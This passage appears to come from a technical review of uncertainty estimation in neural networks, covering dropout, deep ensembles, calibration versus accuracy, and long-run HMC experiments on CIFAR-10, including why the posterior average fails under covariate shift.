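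Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, raised a more practical objection, that the spread of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. In a small example, a model's output is the sum of 100 weights, dropout deletes each weight with probability one half and doubles the survivors, and the model is trained to predict a quantity whose observed average is 5. The average squared error is lowest when every weight is $5/101$, which gives the output a standard deviation of 0.50 across dropout masks, whether there are a hundred observations or a million. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the average would be about 0.1 after a hundred observations and 0.001 after a million. With 10,000 weights, the dropout spread would be 0.05, so in this example it reflects the size of the network and the dropout rate, not the amount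 of evidence.

A user can tune the dropout rate on held-out data or learn it during training, as Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). Learning the rate allows the spread of the predictions to fall as data grow. Mohan and Scaife chose where to apply dropout based on performance, and settled on a 50% rate before each of the last two layers.

The theorem on gaps between clusters has a dropout version too, and for a network with one hidden layer the proof is short. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance of the output over masks is

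$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k\theta_k^2\,\max(0,\,u_k\!\cdot\! x+b_k)^2,$$

where $u_k$ and $b_k$ are the incoming weights and the offset of unit $k$. Each squared term is a convex function of $x$, one that never bulges upwards, and so is their sum. Between any two inputs the variance therefore cannot exceed the larger of the two end values. Such a network cannot be less certain in the gap than it is at both clusters.

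### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains $M$ copies of a network from different random starting weights, each on the full training set in a different random order, and averages their predicted probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed this as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Ensembles work because the training loss of a network has many valleys, and different starts usually lead to different ones. In the cat example, the network that predicts 0.25 has learned a different solution from the other two. An ensemble covers several solutions with a single point each, while a mean-field Gaussian covers the neighbourhood of one solution.

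In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued against contrasting deep ensembles with Bayesian methods. In their view, the goal is to approximate the Bayesian model average with a handful of network evaluations. Networks close together in weight space make similar predictions, so it is better to average good networks whose predictions differ. By that standard, an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average better than many methods that are called Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues later found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of long HMC runs than those of mean-field variational inference were.

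The case against treating a deep ensemble as Bayesian is that nothing in its training makes the members follow the posterior. A valley's share of the members depends on how often random starts lead to it, whereas the posterior weights each valley by the probability it contains. Suppose the posterior gives the third network's valley 10% and the other two 45% each. The Bayesian average is then $0.45\cdot0.95+0.45\cdot0.90+0.10\cdot0.25=0.86$, while the ensemble's is 0.70. Adding members would not close the gap if random starts keep reaching the three valleys equally often. The ensemble also differs from the posterior when there is only one valley, as in linear regression with weight decay. Every member then converges to the same weights, so the ensemble expresses no uncertainty, but the posterior still has nonzero width.

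Wild, Ghalebikesabi, Sejdinovic and Knoblauch (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe deep ensembles and Bayesian methods in one framework, which treats learning as a search over probability distributions on the weights. The Bayesian version minimises the expected loss plus a KL penalty that keeps the distribution close to the prior, and its solution is the posterior. Training an ensemble corresponds to minimising the expected loss alone, so the members converge to local minima in proportions determined by their random starting points. Restoring the penalty amounts to adding noise to the training of each member, much as SGLD does, and this version converges to the posterior.

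Whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian depends on the definition. It can qualify if the term requires a useful estimate of the averaged prediction, made from a few networks. Experiments can check how good that estimate is. A standard ensemble does not qualify if the term requires a procedure that approaches the posterior as the computing budget grows. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey lists deep ensembles under trained members, and VI, Monte Carlo dropout and Markov chain methods under posterior sampling.

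### Costs

The table below uses the computing budgets that Izmailov and colleagues published for HMC, VI and deep ensembles, all with the same network on CIFAR-10. The 800 epochs for VI include training the ordinary network it started from. They did not run dropout, so its number of runs comes from Mohan and Scaife. The letter $d$ stands for the number of weights in one network.

The training column is a poor guide to waiting time, because ensemble members can train at the same time on separate machines, while each step of an HMC chain can't start until the previous one finishes. The last column matters most once a model is in use, because every extra run delays each answer. Users can shorten the delay by keeping fewer samples, but this makes the average somewhat less precise.

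| Method | Numbers to store | Training, in epochs | Network runs per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | $d$ | 500 | 1 |
| HMC, three chains | $720\,d$ | more than 60 million | 720 |
| SGLD, five chains | $4{,}500\,d$ | 50,000 | 4,500 |
| Mean-field VI | $2d$ | 800 | 50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $d$ | about as for one ordinary network | 200 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | $50\,d$ | 25,000 | 50 |

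## Why accuracy and calibration can move apart in theory

A classifier can in theory have both the best possible accuracy and perfect calibration. Suppose it gave the true probability of each class for every input and predicted the most likely class. Its chance of being right on an input would be the largest of those probabilities, and no other rule could do better, because no class has a higher probability. It would also be perfectly calibrated. For example, its predictions would be correct 80% of the time on inputs where its confidence is 0.8.

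Ordinary training aims at a classifier with the best possible accuracy and perfect calibration, because log loss (the NLL) is a proper score. A network with unlimited data, enough flexibility and perfect optimisation would reach it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) attributes miscalibration in practice to model mismatch and overfitting. In Bayesian neural networks, approximate inference is a third cause.

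### Splitting the Brier score

The split of a proper score into a calibration part and a refinement part is easy to derive for the Brier score. Take two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Let $f$ be the predicted probability of class 1, $Y$ the true label, and $C$ the share of class 1 among all inputs that receive the same prediction $f$. A calibrated model has $C=f$. Counting the squared error for class 1 only, which is half the sum over both classes, the score splits as

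$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-f)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[(f-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[C(1-C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

To prove it, we square $Y-f=(Y-C)+(C-f)$, which gives the cross term $2(Y-C)(C-f)$. Within a group of inputs that share a prediction, $C-f$ is constant and $Y-C$ averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero. The average of $(Y-f)^2$ over the group is therefore $(C-f)^2$ plus the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $C$, which is $C(1-C)$.

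The refinement error is small when each group consists almost entirely of one class. It is related to accuracy but is more informative. Suppose one model is 80% confident on every input and right 80% of the time. Another is 100% confident and always right on 60% of inputs, and 50% confident and right half the time on the rest. Both have 80% accuracy and perfect calibration, but the refinement error is 0.16 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, which identifies the inputs on which its predictions are reliable.

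In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give the same split for every proper loss. For log loss, the calibration term is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies $C$ and the predictions, and the refinement term is the average entropy of $C$. They also prove that the calibration term equals the loss removed by the best possible relabelling of the model's outputs, which is the idea behind V-ECE. The refinement term is the loss that remains.

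### Two models that rank differently on different scores

In this example, two classes are equally common. Model A is right 90% of the time on each class and always has a confidence of 0.99. Model B is right 80% of the time on each class and always has a confidence of 0.80. The table also includes a version of A with higher confidence, and a predictor that ignores the input and gives each class its base rate (its overall frequency).

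| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| A, more confident | 90% | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.692 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Base rate | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

B is better calibrated than A, but A has a better Brier score and log loss because its advantage in refinement outweighs its overconfidence. A's overconfidence is also easier to correct than B's poorer refinement. Replacing A's 0.99 with 0.90 would reduce its ECE to zero and its log loss to 0.325, whereas no such replacement can improve B.

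Raising A's confidence to 0.999 changes none of its answers and barely moves its Brier score. Its log loss, however, rises to 0.692, practically the same as a coin flip's, even though A is right nine times in ten. B ranks ahead on log loss once A's confidence passes about 0.993.

The base-rate predictor is calibrated but useless, because it gives every input the same prediction. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) lists it and the true conditional probabilities as the two extreme predictors that are always perfectly calibrated. Some training methods improve calibration partly by moving a model towards the base rate. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) studied label smoothing, which trains a network to give a little probability to the wrong classes, in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*. In one of their examples, it lowered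 ECE from 0.048 to 0.039, but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 90% to 78%.

Singh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between calibration and refinement. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* that the conflict is unavoidable only if the total error stays constant, since two terms with a fixed sum cannot both fall. Their training method raised a 50-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.9% to 76.1% and cut its ECE from 0.060 to 0.052. But adding the method to mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.8% and raised ECE from 0.055 to 0.27.

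### Accuracy depends on direction and calibration on scale

Berta and colleagues also worked out a case in which accuracy and calibration depend on separate properties of a model. The inputs of two equally common classes follow Gaussians of the same shape, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If all coordinates are independent with variance 1, the true probability of class 1 is $\sigma(w^*\!\cdot x)$, where $w^*=2\mu$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A linear classifier $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ has the error rate

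$$\Phi\bigl(-\tfrac12\lVert w^*\rVert\cos\theta\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. It is calibrated when $\lVert w\rVert=\lVert w^*\rVert\cos\theta$. So the direction of the weights fixes the accuracy, and their length affects only the confidence.

Let $\lVert w^*\rVert=2$. A classifier whose weight vector points in the same direction as $w^*$ is correct 84% of the time, whatever the vector's length. At length 4 it doubles every logit, so it predicts 0.98 where the true probability is 0.88. A classifier whose weight vector is 60 degrees away from $w^*$ is correct 69% of the time, but at length 1 it is perfectly calibrated.

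Training sets the direction and length of the weight vector together, from the same limited data. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many inputs and many examples, Berta and colleagues prove that the penalty that minimizes refinement error differs from the one that minimizes calibration error. In the weight-decay experiment by Guo and colleagues, calibration likewise kept improving as weight decay increased, even after accuracy had peaked. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimized neither.

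### Why single networks become overconfident

Log loss falls when a network becomes more confident in answers that are already right. In a two-class problem, the margin $m$ is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits is enough to lower the training loss further, and continued training keeps scaling them up.

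Test images are less forgiving, because the network gets some of them wrong and the loss on a confident mistake grows roughly in proportion to the margin. Suppose the network is right on 90% of test images and has a margin of the same size everywhere. The test loss is

$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{-m})+0.1\,\log(1+e^{m}),$$

which is lowest at $m=2.2$, where the confidence is 0.9. Beyond that point the test loss rises while the training loss falls. The two versions of model A, at confidences of 0.99 and 0.999, are what the network would look like at $m=4.6$ and $m=6.9$.

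Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Test loss and test error both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate fell tenfold. For the rest of training, test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, but test loss rose, so longer training improved accuracy and worsened the probabilities. They also found that deeper and wider networks had lower error and higher ECE. Batch normalization, which standardises the signals inside a network, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

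### The relation differs between model families

The 2017 result led many to expect that more accurate networks would be worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested this with 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions found in earlier image networks.

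Within almost every family, larger models were still more accurate and worse calibrated after temperature scaling. The exception was a family pretrained on hashtags, in which larger models improved on both. At equal accuracy, ViT models had lower ECE than BiT models, a family of convolutional networks, and changing the size of a BiT model did not remove the difference. Longer pretraining raised both accuracy and ECE, keeping a model on its family's curve. A comparison across families can therefore show no conflict between accuracy and calibration even though almost every family contains one, so a fair test of Bayesian methods has to keep the architecture fixed.

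The relationship between calibration error and classification error within a model family is easy to mismeasure. Among the BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling was almost linear in classification error, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. Because the estimation bias of ECE is larger for less accurate models, using many bins can make accurate models look better calibrated, relative to less accurate ones, than they are.

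Minderer and colleagues also compared two models from the BiT family to see which a user should prefer. One had a classification error 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The user could decline to predict for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%. This result depends on the small difference in ECE, and a different penalty structure could reverse it.

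Many newer models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the models also differ in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the results show only that the models rank differently on accuracy and calibration. Simple temperature scaling removed this disagreement by cutting the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, which left ConvNeXt both more accurate and better calibrated.

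Larger collections of models show no single relationship between accuracy and calibration either. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 image models and found that training on more data improved both. Fine-tuning models that had first learned from unlabelled images improved most of the qualities they measured, including accuracy, but not calibration. Minderer and colleagues had found that more pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration, though they examined only the BiT family. Results may not even carry over between similar datasets. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), which covers a large set of automatically generated architectures, calibration on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with calibration on CIFAR-100.

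### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, propose an explanation that covers many of these findings. They bound the calibration error on test data by two terms:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}+\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|.$$

The inequality is true of any two numbers. The substance lies in two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss. One is that calibration error on the training set is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still makes many training mistakes. The other is that the last term, the calibration generalization gap, is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. Together they give

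$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}\;\lesssim\;\bigl|\text{test error}-\text{training error}\bigr|.$$

The claim about the training set makes sense because, if a network were overconfident on its training data as a whole, gradient descent could lower the training loss by shrinking the last layer's weights, which would shrink all the logits by a common factor. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) later supported the claim in one more setting. In its experiments, a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached near-zero training ECE under all the training methods compared, once it fitted the training set. The methods differed in ECE only on test data.

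Carrell and colleagues tested both claims mainly on synthetic images of cars and trucks. They trained a small ViT on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, long enough to memorise them, and compared it with the same network trained on a million images seen once each. The network that saw fresh images had a test ECE of at most 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. The memorising network's test error and test ECE both fell until about batch 600. Its test error then kept falling while its ECE rose, and by batch 4,000 the two were close. The bound held for six kinds of architecture.

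On this account, anything that narrows the gap between training and test error, such as more data or stronger regularisation, should also improve calibration. When networks memorise their training set, their confidence approaches 1 on every input, so ECE approaches one minus accuracy, and the more accurate of two such networks must be better calibrated. Carrell and colleagues saw this when they trained on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, where final ECE increased almost linearly with final test error.

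The prediction fails in several situations, most commonly when training lowers the training error faster than the test error. A network with 20% training error and 22% test error has a gap of 0.02, so its ECE should be at most about 0.02. If further training brings the errors to 0% and 10%, the network is much more accurate, but its ECE can now be as high as about 0.10. This happened to the memorising ViT after batch 600.

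The bound also sets only an upper limit on the ECE. ConvNeXt had a lower test error than the older ViT (0.138 against 0.182) but was worse calibrated, even though each model's ECE was below its test error. Changing the training objective can also make the first claim fail, since a network trained on smoothed or blended labels learns to give lower confidence than the original labels warrant. Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universal and leave open when each one holds. Their main experiments used no data augmentation, although most image training does.

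Accuracy figures alone cannot settle calibration when the data change. By the triangle inequality, the calibration error is at least the distance between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\bigl|\text{accuracy}-\text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, contains this bound and a proof that a loss of accuracy between two domains is compatible with a calibration error of either 0 or 1/2. For example, suppose a grader scores half the answers 1 and the other half 0. In one domain, every answer scored 1 is right and every answer scored 0 is wrong. In the other, every answer has an even chance of being right, whatever its score. Half the answers are right in each domain, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

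### Averaging cannot raise mean confidence

The proof that averaging predictions cannot raise confidence takes two steps. Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. For every class $k$,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}p_{mk}\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m}\max_j p_{mj},$$

because each term on the left is at most the matching term on the right. The inequality holds for the class with the highest average too, so

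$$\max_k\frac1M\sum_{m}p_{mk}\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m}\max_j p_{mj}.$$

The left side is the confidence of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the members' average confidence. They are equal when all members share a top class, and otherwise the averaged prediction has lower confidence. The proof makes no assumption about where the members come from, so it applies to HMC samples, draws from a variational Gaussian, dropout masks and separately trained networks.

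Whether the loss of confidence from averaging helps calibration depends on the members. Suppose three networks each have 80% accuracy on a two-class problem and make independent mistakes. All three agree on 52% of inputs and are right on 98.5% of those. They split two to one on the other 48%, where the majority is right 80% of the time. The averaged prediction is therefore right on 89.6% of inputs, whatever confidence the members share. If each member's confidence is 0.80, the average's confidence is 0.80 when they agree and $(0.80+0.80+0.20)/3=0.60$ when they split. If each member's confidence is 0.99, the average's confidence is 0.99 when they agree and 0.66 when they split.

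| | Members with confidence 0.80 | Members with confidence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of one member | 0 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of the average | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Mean confidence of the average | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| ECE of the average | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Brier score of one member | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.122 | 0.094 |

Averaging the calibrated members raises accuracy by almost ten points, but it also raises the ECE from 0 to 0.19. Averaging the overconfident members raises accuracy by the same amount and reduces the ECE from 0.19 to 0.07. The overconfident members also form the ensemble with the better Brier score, although each is worse than a calibrated member. The calibrated members' average confidence is too low on unanimous answers, because three independent networks that agree at 0.80 are much stronger evidence than one network at 0.80, but their average is still 0.80.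 Real networks make correlated mistakes, so both the gain in accuracy and the underconfidence are smaller in practice.

Wu and Gales prove the general result. Call a model globally calibrated if its mean confidence equals its accuracy. If the members and their average are all globally calibrated, then

$$\text{accuracy of average}=\text{its mean confidence}\le\text{members' mean confidence}=\text{members' mean accuracy}.$$

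If the members of an ensemble are calibrated and averaging their predictions improves on their average accuracy, the ensemble must therefore be underconfident. Its average predicted probability for each class still matches how often that class occurs, because this is true of every member, so the error appears only in the confidence of the chosen class.

If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose, the exact Bayesian model average is calibrated and has the highest expected accuracy of any prediction made from the data. A single network drawn from the posterior is no more accurate on average, and it is at least as confident because averaging predictions cannot raise confidence above the members' average. Its average confidence is therefore at least as high as its accuracy, so the networks are generally overconfident, and calibrating each one before averaging would spoil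 the calibration of the average. This argument does not extend to a wrong prior or an approximate posterior, where the members may be too overconfident, or not overconfident enough, for their average to be calibrated.

### How ensembles of calibrated networks behave in practice

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect on CIFAR-100, with the same networks before and after temperature scaling.

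| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, overconfident | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |

The two inequalities above predict part of this result. The scaled networks have 70.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.021, so their mean confidence is at most 72.9%. Their ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed that limit, and its accuracy is 78.4%, so its ECE must be at least 0.055. The measured ECE was 0.132, more than twice that minimum, because disagreement among the members lowers the ensemble's confidence well below the limit. As in the three-network example, the ensemble of overconfident networks also had the better Brier score.

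Rahaman and Thiery give a formula for how much disagreement costs. For two classes they define a score, DC, as the Brier score minus the average of $p(1-p)$. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal-weight average of $M$ models,

$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_i \mathrm{DC}(p_i)-\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr].$$

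The last term is the average squared difference between members. In the three-network example with calibrated members, it is 0.077, so the score falls from 0 to −0.077. Diversity among members makes an ensemble more accurate and also lowers its confidence.

Wu and Gales found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network: after they calibrated each member with its own temperature, the ensembles were underconfident in every case. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites this result in favour of calibrating an ensemble as a whole. Without temperature scaling, the ensembles' calibration varied with the architecture. An ensemble of DenseNet-121 networks, which are deep, had an ECE of 0.016, so its members' overconfidence roughly offset the underconfidence that averaging adds. An ensemble of LeNets, small networks that Guo and colleagues had found well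 calibrated individually on the same dataset, had an ECE of 0.116.

Adding members to an ensemble can also produce a trade-off. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. Going from one network to 15 improved the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432 but raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.139. Most of the increase in ECE came with the first four networks.

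Averaging also worsened calibration in other methods when the members were trained with mixup. With Monte Carlo dropout on the full CIFAR-100 training set, ECE rose from 0.049 for a single pass to 0.091 for the average of 20 passes. With SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, it rose from 0.033 to 0.055. Rahaman and Thiery suspect that underconfidence from averaging also partly explains why Bayesian networks often predict better with a cold posterior, whose samples are more concentrated and so disagree less.

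## Experiments that include long-run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Most comparisons of Bayesian methods only score each method on test data. If mean-field VI scores worse than a deep ensemble, the cause may be VI's Gaussian approximation. Alternatively, the posterior itself may predict badly, and the ensemble may do better because it departs from the posterior. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also have an accurate sample of the posterior. With a long HMC run as that sample, they can measure how far each faster method is from the posterior, then check whether the closer methods are more accurate, better calibrated, both or neither. Few such experiments exist because HMC needs so much computation, and the networks they use are small by current standards.

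### The reference run on CIFAR-10

The largest of these reference runs, by Izmailov and colleagues, took the equivalent of more than 60 million training epochs on 512 TPU chips. They trained a 20-layer residual network, ResNet-20, on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which divides evenly among the chips. They used the same images for every competing method. They ran three HMC chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks to average.

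They adapted the network to the sampler. Batch normalization makes the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, so they switched to a normalization that treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU with a smooth function, which raised the acceptance rate. They left out data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, because the altered copies have no clear place in the likelihood. The accuracies are therefore modest for CIFAR-10. Every method's settings were tuned for validation accuracy rather than calibration.

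To compare a method with HMC they used two measures. Write $\hat p_k(x)$ for the probability that HMC gives to class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ for the other method's probability. Agreement is the share of test images on which the two predict the same class:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Bigl[\arg\max_k \hat p_k(x_i)=\arg\max_k p_k(x_i)\Bigr].$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other, averaged over the images:

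$$\text{total variation}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\sum_k\bigl|\hat p_k(x_i)-p_k(x_i)\bigr|.$$

Two methods that predict the same class can have a larger total variation between their predictions than two methods that predict different classes. If HMC gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.30 while an ensemble gives 0.95 and 0.05, they agree on the class, but the total variation is 0.25. If one method gives 0.52 and 0.48 and the other gives 0.48 and 0.52, they disagree on the class, but the total variation is only 0.04.

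The table gives results on ordinary and corrupted test images, with methods ordered by total variation on the ordinary images. The HMC row compares one chain with the average of the other two, so it shows how closely separate HMC chains agree. The cyclical version of SGHMC repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, and the preconditioned version also rescales the step for each weight.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
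|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.91% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.43% | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.38% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.20% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.80% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46% | 91.0% | 0.111 | 73.42% | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 76.99% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
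| Mean-field VI | 86.45% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.40% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One network | 83.44% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.04% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

On ordinary images, the closer a method was to HMC in total variation, the more accurate it was. The one exception among the seven methods that use less compute was the preconditioned sampler, which was slightly closer than the ensemble but a percentage point less accurate. This link is partly arithmetic, since two accurate classifiers cannot disagree often. The ensemble is right on 88.49% of images and HMC on 89.64%, so they must agree on at least 78.1%. Their measured agreement was 91.5%, well above that minimum, so the ensemble also shared many of HMC's mistakes or near-mistakes.

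The ensemble was clearly closer to HMC than mean-field VI was, even though VI, unlike the ensemble, is designed to approximate the posterior. The ensemble and SGLD were about equally close to HMC. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat SGLD on total variation distance, but their results give 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD. Agreement was nearly equal.

### More accurate and less well calibrated

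The methods ranked differently on calibration than on accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues drew reliability curves for six of the methods on CIFAR-10. The single network was very overconfident. All the averaged methods were underconfident, with the deep ensemble and mean-field VI closest to the diagonal. HMC gave lower confidences than either of them, and SGLD and the preconditioned sampler had curves much like HMC's. On this dataset, then, methods close to the posterior shared its accuracy and its underconfidence. VI was three points less accurate than HMC but better calibrated.

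In the paper's main comparison, however, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB (film reviews labeled positive or negative), the methods that average predictions had similar expected calibration errors (ECEs), and the single network had the worst. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its better separation of the classes must therefore have outweighed its underconfidence. Underconfidence is also easier to correct than poor class separation, because temperature scaling can reduce it.

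Since an exact Bayesian average under a correct model is calibrated, HMC's underconfidence means that the model is wrong in some respect or that the chains are inexact. The individual samples were not underconfident. For some test images, successive samples gave the true class a probability near 1, then near 0, then near 1 again. Averaging turned these extreme probabilities into moderate ones, as it does in ensembles of overconfident networks, but here it went too far and made the predictions underconfident.

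Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the individual samples' extreme predictions come from the prior. A Gaussian prior with a large variance favours large weights, which make classifiers confident, and if a network is flexible enough to fit every training label, the training data provide no evidence against that confidence. This would explain why HMC's results changed little over a wide range of prior variances. HMC beat the single network at every variance in that range. The shape of the prior also mattered little. On IMDB, with 80 samples from one chain, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior (ECE 0.029), 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians (ECE 0.025) and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior (ECE 0.024). The mixture was less accurate but better calibrated than the single Gaussian, though the differences are too small to establish a trade-off.

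Another test varied only the precision of the sampler. In runs of 50 iterations without the accept step, the log-likelihood was −0.331 at a step size that would give a 72% acceptance rate, −0.341 at step sizes that would give 46% or 22%, and −0.895 at one that would give 12.5%. Longer trajectories also improved accuracy and log-likelihood, while ECE stayed low throughout. Simulating the posterior more faithfully therefore improved predictions, though most of the gain came from avoiding the least precise setting.

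On five small regression datasets, HMC usually had both the lowest RMSE and the highest log-likelihood. The exception was a dataset of Boston house prices, where SWAG and subspace inference, which samples only a few directions in weight space, had slightly lower RMSE than HMC but much worse log-likelihoods.

### The reversal on corrupted images

The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage at five intensities. Izmailov and colleagues trained all the methods on clean images and averaged the results over 16 kinds of damage. HMC fell from first place to last, at 70.91% accuracy, about the same as the single network. The ensemble reached 76.99% and SGLD 78.80%. Compared with its accuracy on clean images, HMC lost almost 19 points, while the ensemble, VI and the single network lost 11 or 12.

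On corrupted images, closeness to HMC no longer predicted accuracy. The cyclical sampler was again the closest, yet it was less accurate than plain SGLD, which was further from HMC. HMC's log-likelihood was also poor on most types of corruption. Its ECE results were mixed, so it was not clearly worse calibrated on these images, even where it was much less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that an approximate method may do well on corrupted data because it approximates the posterior poorly.

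HMC still had some use for detecting images from outside the classes it was trained on. The probability that a random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random CIFAR-100 image was 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. With SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, in place of CIFAR-100, the probabilities were 0.881 and 0.853. HMC's confidence thus dropped at least as reliably as the ensemble's on unfamiliar objects, although HMC did worse than the ensemble on corrupted images of familiar ones.

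### Why the posterior average fails there

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explained this a few months later. Its simplest example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and a weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, that weight's posterior is the same as its prior. Every HMC sample therefore gives the corner pixels random weights. This does no harm on clean test images, but when noise brightens the corners, each sampled network adds a random signal to its first layer.

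Averaging over samples does not cancel the signals from dead pixels. Suppose a ReLU unit receives zero input from the rest of the image, and its weight on one dead pixel is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If noise sets that pixel to 1, the unit outputs zero in half the samples and a positive value in the other half, so its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ instead of zero. With a hundred such pixels set to 1, the unit's input has a standard deviation of 10 and its average output is 4.0. A single network trained with weight decay avoids this problem because the penalty shrinks every weight that does not help the fit, so the network ignores the dead pixels.

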